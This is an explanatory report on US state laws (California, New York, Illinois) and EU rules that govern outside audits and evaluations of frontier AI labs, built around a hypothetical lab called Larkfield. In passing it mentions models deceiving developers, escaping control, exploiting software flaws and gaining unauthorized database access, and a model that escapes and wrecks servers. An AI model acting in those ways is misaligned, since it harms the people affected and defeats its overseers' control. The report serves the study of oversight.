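# Independent scrutiny of frontier AI labs under current law and under proposals for a wider mandate

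## What is independent scrutiny of a frontier lab, and who decides how much there is?

A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. US lawmakers usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which a company can estimate before it starts training. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to measure capability itself, and count a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set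 of benchmarks. That threshold rises as the best systems improve. Because SB 53's threshold is a fixed number, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

The laws on these companies deal with catastrophic risk, which is much narrower than all the harm AI can do. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Discrimination, for instance, falls outside the definition.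 Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, notes that some once-hypothetical dangers have now occurred, since models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. But *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) found no deaths on a large scale and no damage above $1 billion in the incidents that leading labs have disclosed.

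Independent scrutiny means that people outside the lab examine its models, safeguards or conduct. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), treats "third-party assessment" as a name for several related practices. Outsiders may have fewer conflicts of interest than the lab's own staff, and they may know things the staff do not. But these practices address different questions, so a lab can do well on one and badly on another.

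### Four kinds of review

Suppose that a lab called Larkfield plans to release a new model in three weeks. Like its real counterparts, Larkfield has a frontier AI framework, the document in which a lab states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, Larkfield promises that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will hold the release until its filters stop 95 percent of attempts to get such help. Tests show that the new model could provide this help. Larkfield's engineers build filters and find that they stop 97 percent of attempts, and the head of safety signs off.

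An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, Larkfield might give outside biologists and security researchers ten days to get past the model's filters. If they succeed in one attempt out of five, that result describes the model but doesn't settle what Larkfield should do next. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says outside testers can either check a lab's safety conclusion by a different method or supply skills and staff that the lab lacks. Only the first use provides much scrutiny of the lab.

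A **compliance audit** compares what the lab did with what its framework promised. The auditor reads Larkfield's test records and sign-offs to check whether the tests came before the decision to release and whether the filters met the 95 percent mark. Larkfield passes if the auditor accepts the company's own measurement, but fails if the auditor uses the outside testers' result of 80 percent. It would pass either way if it had promised only 50 percent. Illinois chose this kind of review for its new law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors under the law confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

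In an **adequacy assessment**, the assessor judges whether the promise itself was good enough. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.95^100) of getting through at least once. An assessor might conclude that Larkfield needs to ban accounts that keep trying, or that a framework that omits cyberattacks is inadequate. Either conclusion requires a standard from outside Larkfield. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge labs against regulations and industry best practice as well as the labs' own stated policies, and they concede that this only works where meaningful standards exist.

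In a **government inspection**, officials use legal powers to demand documents, question staff or test a model, whether or not the lab agrees. They may do any of the three jobs above. Some government testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have instead worked with the labs' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that these two bodies have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

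People in the field disagree about how far one reviewer should combine these jobs. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck, of the safety research group Redwood Research, separates producing facts from analysing evidence. On this view, a penetration test of a lab's security and an overall judgment of its risk take different skills, and there is little reason for one organization to do both. Buck expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the relevant facts and the companies to report the rest, and finds it odd that papers such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine the two tasks. The division of labour seems sensible, but the Larkfield case shows a drawback, which is that an analyst who works only from the company's figures will start from 97 percent.

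The terms for independent scrutiny don't make clear what it involves. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for judging an organization as well as for testing a model, and "audit" for a review that verifies a lab's claims and measures its practices against standards. Journalists use the terms even more loosely. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) both cover the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. The first headline refers to "independent audits", while the second article describes outside evaluators embedded in the labs. Those arrangements could affect labs and reviewers very differently.

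### Why published documents are not enough

Labs already publish a lot, including frameworks and the reports known as system cards that accompany new models. But a reader who learns from Larkfield's system card that the filters stop 97 percent of attempts would still want to know who made the attempts, how long they tried, and whether the engineers changed the filters afterwards. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

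There are good reasons for some of the gaps. If Larkfield published the requests that got past its filters, it would be showing people how to bypass them. SB 53 lets a developer redact its documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Other evidence concerns models the public can't use, because the lab uses them only internally or gives selected customers a version with fewer guardrails. Testing the public product reveals little about those models.

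Publishing everything wouldn't settle the question either, since most readers couldn't interpret the records. Even specialists struggle, and CDT calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. Outsiders also have to decide how to rate a company that discloses little. Buck recalls that AI Lab Watch, a project that scored companies on public evidence, at first rated Google poorly on security because Google disclosed little about it, which made the ratings less credible to some people at Google DeepMind. But assuming that undisclosed security was good would have rewarded any company with something to hide.

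The lab also has an interest in the answer. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Larkfield's staff, with a release three weeks away and a competitor close behind, can sincerely believe their 97 percent figure and still be wrong. The working group that California's governor convened on frontier AI wrote in 2025 that "Transparency alone is insufficient", and recalled how tobacco companies had distorted public understanding despite the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the passage in support of mandatory verification.

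An outside reviewer can close part of the gap by examining the private evidence in confidence and publishing a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. The label fits because the public now has to trust the reviewer instead of Larkfield. How much the public should trust the reviewer depends on the terms of the review.

### The seven choices

Someone has to settle those seven terms. For each one, the table describes what might happen if Larkfield sets it and what might happen if it is set by law.

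| Choice | Larkfield decides | The law decides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outside review happens | It invites reviewers for this model and skips the next one | It must undergo review whether it wants to or not |
| Who does it | It hires a firm that it knows and likes | It hires from a licensed list, or an agency assigns the reviewer |
| What it covers | Biological weapons, in the release version only | Cyberattacks, security and internal use of the model as well |
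| Against what standard | Its own framework | A standard that the company did not write |
| With what access | Black-box access: reviewers send inputs and read outputs | Test records, staff interviews and the model without its filters |
| How often | Once, in the weeks before release | Every year, and again after a serious incident or major change |
| Who sees the result and must act on it | Managers read the report, publish a paragraph and keep the release date | A regulator gets the full report, and Larkfield must fix the fault or delay |

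A law can settle one of these and leave the others open. If a statute required only that every frontier lab have an outside review once a year, Larkfield could comply by hiring its friendly firm, limiting it to a single test through black-box access and keeping the report private. Illinois law settles more than that, but auditors there still check a lab largely against a framework that the lab itself wrote.

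Where no law applies, the lab makes most of the decisions, even after it has let outsiders in. Brundage and colleagues describe access to non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, with developers able to influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Timing matters because labs keep changing their systems after release, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. If Larkfield loosens its filters in the second month because customers complain, the results of the ten-day test no longer apply to the product.

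The last choice gets the least attention, but it can make the other six ineffective. Larkfield might still release the model after the testers report their one-in-five result. Broadband Breakfast reports that Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab and formerly worked on responsible AI at Meta, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

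The law need not make all seven choices in detail. Labs hold much of the technical expertise, and a test that legislators write into a statute may be obsolete before it takes effect. Review also costs more when more certainty is wanted, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "assurance levels" to mark the difference. Some choices may be best left to neither legislators nor labs. For example, they want auditors to set their own measures, whereas a lab might prefer auditors to confirm the ones it has picked. On the first choice, however, their argument supports making review compulsory or nearly so, because if it is optional, the careful labs pay for it, their rivals save the expense, and the public remains exposed to whichever company is weakest.

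### Disclosing a review and undergoing one

Laws on frontier AI often mention third parties without requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. With each new model, it must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Larkfield could apparently meet the second duty by truthfully reporting that none were involved. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) supports this reading, explaining that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risk. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address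 opponents' objections.

The disclosure duty still constrains developers somewhat, because SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If Larkfield writes in its framework that outside biologists will test every model, it has to let them. But the promise is voluntary, and Larkfield can drop it later if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

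There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and lawmakers who wait may leave society open to serious harm. Compulsory disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. It may also shame a lab that reports no outside reviewers when a competitor lists many. But ARI argues that without a robust verification requirement, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. A lapse like Larkfield's seems likely to escape enforcement, because the published figure looks fine and the trouble is in records that no outsider has read.

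From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's rules on frameworks each year (statute quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). A large developer that retained no auditor would violate the law. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. The company still decides what its processes are intended to do, so a lab with a weak framework could pass the audit every year.

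### The position in December 2026

Disclosure duties are now common, while compulsory outside review is rare or has yet to take effect. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*; the Illinois audits are more than a year away. The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. At a meeting with White House officials on December 3, six companies that had signed a voluntary accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which would make regular outside review compulsory, but Congress has passed neither. Democrats won both houses in November and face a Republican president. In *November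 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think voters have given lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but find it unclear what Congress will do with it and expect that the states may move faster. Australia's government announced in November that it would legislate to make frontier companies allow independent evaluation of their models, but it has published no draft law or start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

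## What do US state laws require labs to show to outsiders?

In July 2026 Illinois became the third US state, after California and New York, to pass a law on frontier labs. The three laws follow what *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls "the same core regulatory template". All three require large labs to publish documents about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to officials. Only Illinois also requires them to hire outsiders to check their work, starting in 2028.

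### What labs must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern for New York and Illinois, which use the same computing threshold and the same threshold of $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. Before the California law took effect, the law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

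With each new model, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must publish only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It does not have to describe any safety tests, even if the model is dangerous. California business groups objected to this gap in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can build models with capabilities similar to those of the largest labs' models.

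A large developer's transparency report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. The developer must also publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the risks of internal use and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model). California and Illinois require the lab to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires the lab to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's attorney general may therefore have a better case against a vague framework, but the wording still lets the lab decide what to do about each topic.

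Some information goes only to officials. A large lab must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the lab can set the alternative schedule itself, but in New York the state office in charge must agree to it. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests. Officials therefore learn something about models that outsiders can't test, though the lab is their source.

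Labs must also report any "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and death or injury that results from a lab losing control of a model or someone stealing or tampering with its weights. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it. If a model escaped Larkfield's control and wrecked another company's servers, Larkfield might have nothing to report as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model had not deceived Larkfield.

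The three laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties than in what they ask labs to publish.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
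| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has grounds to believe one occurred | 72 hours, on the same test |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

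For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. Each state's attorney general has to go to court to collect it. New York and Illinois officials can also charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement, which identifies its offices, main owners and contacts.

### What the laws ask about third parties

New York legislators copied SB 53's two provisions on third parties almost word for word. As in California, a large lab must describe how it uses third parties and how far they were involved with each model, but it doesn't have to use any. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), contrasts both laws with the Illinois act because neither requires an annual third-party audit.

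The wording of both laws gives labs a lot of discretion even when they use outside evaluators. Neither law defines a third-party evaluator or requires one to be independent, so a consultancy in which Larkfield owns shares could count as one. Larkfield also doesn't have to name its evaluators, disclose how long they had access to the model, or reveal what it forbade them to publish.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required most of this. According to a July 2025 description of that draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, labs would have had to publish the results of risk assessments by the third parties they hired. They would also have had to disclose how much access those parties had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and how the lab had restricted their work or what they could say about it. Labs' safety protocols would have had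 to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. Under that draft, Larkfield would have had to publish that its biologists and security researchers had ten days and got past the filters one time in five. Under the final law, it could perhaps mention only that outside experts took part, if it treated their test as separate from the assessments its framework calls for.

New York could require more without passing another law, because the state's new office can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The act lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, so the office could plausibly make labs name their evaluators and describe the terms of access. It is less clear that the office could make labs hire evaluators, because the act's examples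 of further requirements all concern information, such as sending the framework to the office.

### How stronger duties fell away

California legislators have twice tried to make audits compulsory. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor and created a state board to set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". The long extract from his veto message that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reprinted contains no criticism of the audits.

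SB 53 was a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. On July 16, 2025, the Assembly committee added an annual third-party audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, which the committee chose "to give time for the nascent industry of AI auditors to grow". The committee approved the bill despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said the bill was based on labs "defining their own safety protocols", publishing them and then having to follow them.

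The audit duty stayed in the bill for less than two months. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the September 2 version no longer lists it among the main provisions. On September 11 the committee recorded that legislators had dropped it, along with much else, "to address opposition concerns". They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and the committee noted that this left auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without it. The Assembly passed the bill on September 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

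"Opposition concerns" explains little, because the committee didn't record who had objected to the audits or why. The passages it quoted from trade groups' letters are about trade secrets, reporting deadlines and $1 million fines for possible paperwork errors, but those letters concern a version of the bill that no longer contained the audits. The only practical difficulty on record is a shortage of auditors, which the committee had treated as a reason to delay the audits until 2030. Legislators seem to have dropped them to reduce opposition to the bill, not because they had concluded that audits would fail. Anthropic supported the trimmed version and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

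New York's RAISE Act also became weaker after the legislature first passed it in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version required records of safety tests to be kept in enough detail for third parties to replicate the tests. An auditor could later have used these records to rerun the tests, though the duty itself did not require an audit. The first version also required safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

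Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, and negotiated amendments that she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes lawmakers replacing much of the text with California's, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the changes as aligning the law more closely with California's. The final law includes California's two disclosure duties about third parties but omits the record-keeping duty, which would have preserved test records that helped outsiders check a lab's results.

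### The Illinois audit

Illinois legislators, by contrast, added a compulsory audit to the California text. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Senator Edly-Allen describes its aim as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). Illinois gives auditors about 18 months to prepare, compared with the more than four years that California's committee had wanted.

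Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to retain an auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that qualifies on or after that date has 90 days to retain one. For example, if Larkfield's revenue first passed $500 million in 2027, it would become a large developer on January 1, 2028, and have until March 31 to comply. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit and doesn't link it to the release of a model. The state's requirement to have a framework also begins on January 1, 2028, so an audit in the first few weeks of that year would have very little conduct to examine.

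Larkfield chooses the auditor. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety, and it must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. Larkfield can pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The act doesn't require the auditor to have a license or the state to approve the choice (California's SB 813 and AB 1405 deal with regulating reviewers), and Larkfield can hire a different firm the following year.

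The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 of the act. Section 10 requires a lab to follow a framework, publish transparency reports and send summaries of its internal-use assessments to the state. Because a lab must comply with its framework, the auditor can check each promise in it, such as Larkfield's 95 percent mark. Incident-reporting deadlines and whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether Larkfield complied with them.

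Section 10 also includes SB 53's ban on misleading statements, which usefully widens the audit. If Larkfield had published its 97 percent figure while it had the outside testers' result of 80 percent, the auditor could ask whether the published claim was misleading, as well as whether Larkfield had run the tests it promised.

The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted copies of whatever the lab has published under the act. Larkfield can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets or security. The act doesn't mention interviewing staff or using the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the act has no procedure for settling the dispute if Larkfield disagrees.

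The auditor's report must cover whether the lab "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement. It must also include a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the lab has appointed senior people to carry out its policies and given them the power to do so. So an auditor could report that Larkfield's head of safety has no real power to delay a release, even if Larkfield had kept every promise in its framework. The auditor must also list the staff who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and information used. The lead auditor must sign the report.

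Larkfield receives the report. Within 30 days, it must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report, and send the copy to the state agency and the attorney general. It can first make redactions on the same grounds as under SB 53. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows redactions then too. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, but the audit rules give them no way to do so. Larkfield must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterwards.

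The auditor doesn't have to judge whether 95 percent is a high enough mark, whether Larkfield tests for the right dangers or whether the model is safe to release. The act also doesn't require the auditor to test the model or repeat the lab's own tests. Since every framework must address the ten topics, an auditor could fault Larkfield for leaving out cybersecurity, but would have more trouble faulting it for a weak cybersecurity policy.

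A lab that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A bad report has no automatic consequences, and the lab doesn't have to adopt the report's recommendations. However, a lab that fails to comply with its own framework commits a separate violation, so an auditor who documents such a failure may give the attorney general much of the evidence for a case.

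If Congress passed a frontier AI law that did not override state laws, Illinois could let labs comply with the federal law instead of the Illinois act, but only if the federal law required independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the act's. California and New York allow this kind of substitution only for incident reporting, and neither state's law requires audits.

### Three releases by one lab

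Suppose Larkfield's revenue has exceeded $500 million every year since 2025. It releases one model in November 2026, another in June 2027 and a third in March 2028, and offers each in all three states.

In November 2026, only California's law applies. Larkfield must already have a published framework and must issue a transparency report by the time it releases the model. It can release the model without any outside review, but it must disclose if it used no outside evaluators.

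By June 2027 all three laws are in force. Larkfield has filed disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. It must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in those states and within 15 days in California. It can publish largely the same transparency report for all three, although Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format to make Larkfield's claims easier to verify. None of the laws requires outside review of this model either.

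In March 2028 Larkfield is subject to the Illinois audit duty. It hired an auditor in January, but it can release the model before the auditor has finished. Suppose the auditor reports in November that Larkfield's managers broke the framework by approving the release before the filter tests were complete. Larkfield has until December to publish the redacted report, by which time the public has had the model for about nine months. The attorney general could then sue for a penalty, but the audit wouldn't require Larkfield to withdraw the model. California and New York still require no outside review.

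The answers would differ if Larkfield's framework promised outside testing before every release, because California can penalize a lab for breaking its framework, as can New York from 2027. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Larkfield to promise less.

The table sets the three laws against the seven choices.

| Choice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315, from 2028 |
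|---|---|---|---|
| Whether outside review happens | The lab decides and discloses | The lab decides and discloses | The law requires an audit |
| Who does it | Anyone the lab chooses | Anyone the lab chooses | A competent firm that the lab chooses, with no financial interest on either side |
| What it covers | The lab decides | The lab decides | Compliance with the framework and with the duties on publication, internal-use summaries and truthful statements |
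| Against what standard | The lab decides | The lab decides | The act's requirements and the lab's own framework |
| With what access | The lab decides | The lab decides | All materials reasonably necessary, under security rules that the lab can impose |
| How often | The lab decides | The lab decides | Every year, with no link to releases |
| Who sees the result and must act on it | The public sees a summary of how far evaluators were involved; nobody has to act | The public sees a summary of how far evaluators were involved; nobody has to act | The public and officials see a redacted report; the lab can ignore the recommendations, but the attorney general can sue over violations |

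## What can regulators outside the United States require?

The European Union has more power over frontier labs than any US state does. Its AI Act lets officials demand a lab's documents, test its models and, in urgent cases, stop a release. The Act doesn't require labs to submit their models to outside review, but a voluntary code of practice adds that requirement for labs that sign it, with two exceptions. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. China's government reviews AI services before public release, though largely to control what the public can read.

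### What the AI Act requires of labs

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk". A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is much broader than that of "catastrophic risk" in the US state laws because it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. A model that helped someone manipulate voters on a large scale could qualify even if nobody was hurt.

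The European Commission, the EU's executive, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of the US states' threshold. There is no revenue threshold, so a small company with a powerful model has the same basic duties as Google. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a July 2025 statement by the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years.

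The extra duties are in *Article 55*, which requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattacks. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, so Larkfield's own engineers could run every test. But a test that fell well short of the state of the art would breach the Act, even if Larkfield's framework had promised nothing better.

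A company can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice or a European technical standard. If it does neither, *Article 55* requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

### When the code calls for outside evaluators

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands Article 55's few lines into 40 pages of commitments. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, both its own staff and qualified, independent outsiders must evaluate the model for each systemic risk. Every signatory must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Larkfield couldn't hire outsiders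 to test for biological weapons and leave cyberattacks to its own engineers, unless an exception applied to cyberattacks.

The chapter also defines independence, which the California and New York laws don't. An evaluator must not depend on the lab financially, operationally or for its management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. A consultancy in which Larkfield owned shares would probably fail this test. Evaluators must also have expertise in the risk and in testing models, keep their information secure and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Larkfield would choose the evaluator but have to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

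Evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, so Larkfield's ten-day test would probably be too short. With only three weeks left before the release, Larkfield would have to postpone the release unless it had started the evaluation earlier.

Signatories also have to let an adequate number of independent evaluators study a model free of charge after its release. A lab can't retaliate against these evaluators if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing confidential user data. It also normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. California and New York set no such limits.

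#### Models that are similarly safe

A signatory can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, the safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out on July 10, 2025, or have completed the code's full risk assessment, with the lab judging its risks acceptable and the AI Office receiving a report. The lab must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

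The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The lab doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The lab knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

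*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, illustrates the exception with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a lab shows that the largest model is safe and gives a smaller one similar safeguards, it may not need to repeat all the work for the smaller one. This seems sensible because qualified evaluators are scarce and could spend their time on the more dangerous model.

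The date rule lets a lab use a model from early 2025 as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it. This matters less for flagship models, because a lab can rely on the reference only if the new model is hardly more capable, and a frontier lab's flagship will usually be far more capable than what it sold in early 2025.

A series of small updates is more worrying. Suppose outsiders test one Larkfield model, and Larkfield then releases four updates, each slightly more capable than the last. It is unclear whether an update that skipped outside evaluation can serve as the reference model for the next one. If it can, the fourth update could be much more dangerous than the model outsiders tested, even though each step looked minor. Samwald and colleagues require a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty in these comparisons. If a reference model turns out to be unsafe, the lab has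 six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

#### No qualified evaluator

A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it fails to find qualified ones. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

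Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid while there are few evaluators, because a staff shortage at other organizations could otherwise block a release. But Larkfield writes the call for applications and judges the applicants. It might demand such strict confidentiality that the best evaluators refused to sign, and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The duty to allow for uncertainty is also vague. If Larkfield's engineers measured 97 percent and no outsider checked, Larkfield might treat the figure as 95 percent and still meet its target.

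#### Who decides whether an exception applies

The lab first decides for itself whether an exception applies and doesn't need the AI Office's permission. It must justify using either exception in its Model Report, a confidential document. The office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on the market, but if it considers the lab to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the lab must send an interim report on why it considers the risks acceptable. The interim report doesn't have to include the justification for skipping outside evaluation, so officials might not read Larkfield's until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

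The office can disagree and investigate. But the code is voluntary, so the office would presumably have to show that Larkfield had breached the Act, which doesn't mention outside evaluators.

The lab also decides what to do with an evaluator's findings. A signatory can only release a model if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, but it writes and justifies the criteria itself. If outsiders got past Larkfield's filters one time in five, Larkfield would have to report the result to the AI Office and explain whether the result affected its decision to release the model. This is an improvement on California, where Larkfield could perhaps have left the result out. But the public might learn less than in California, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

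Once a year, signatories to the code must check whether they followed their framework and whether it is still adequate. Compliance audits and adequacy assessments cover the same two questions, but under the code labs can do these checks themselves.

#### Who signed

In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral among its signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list.

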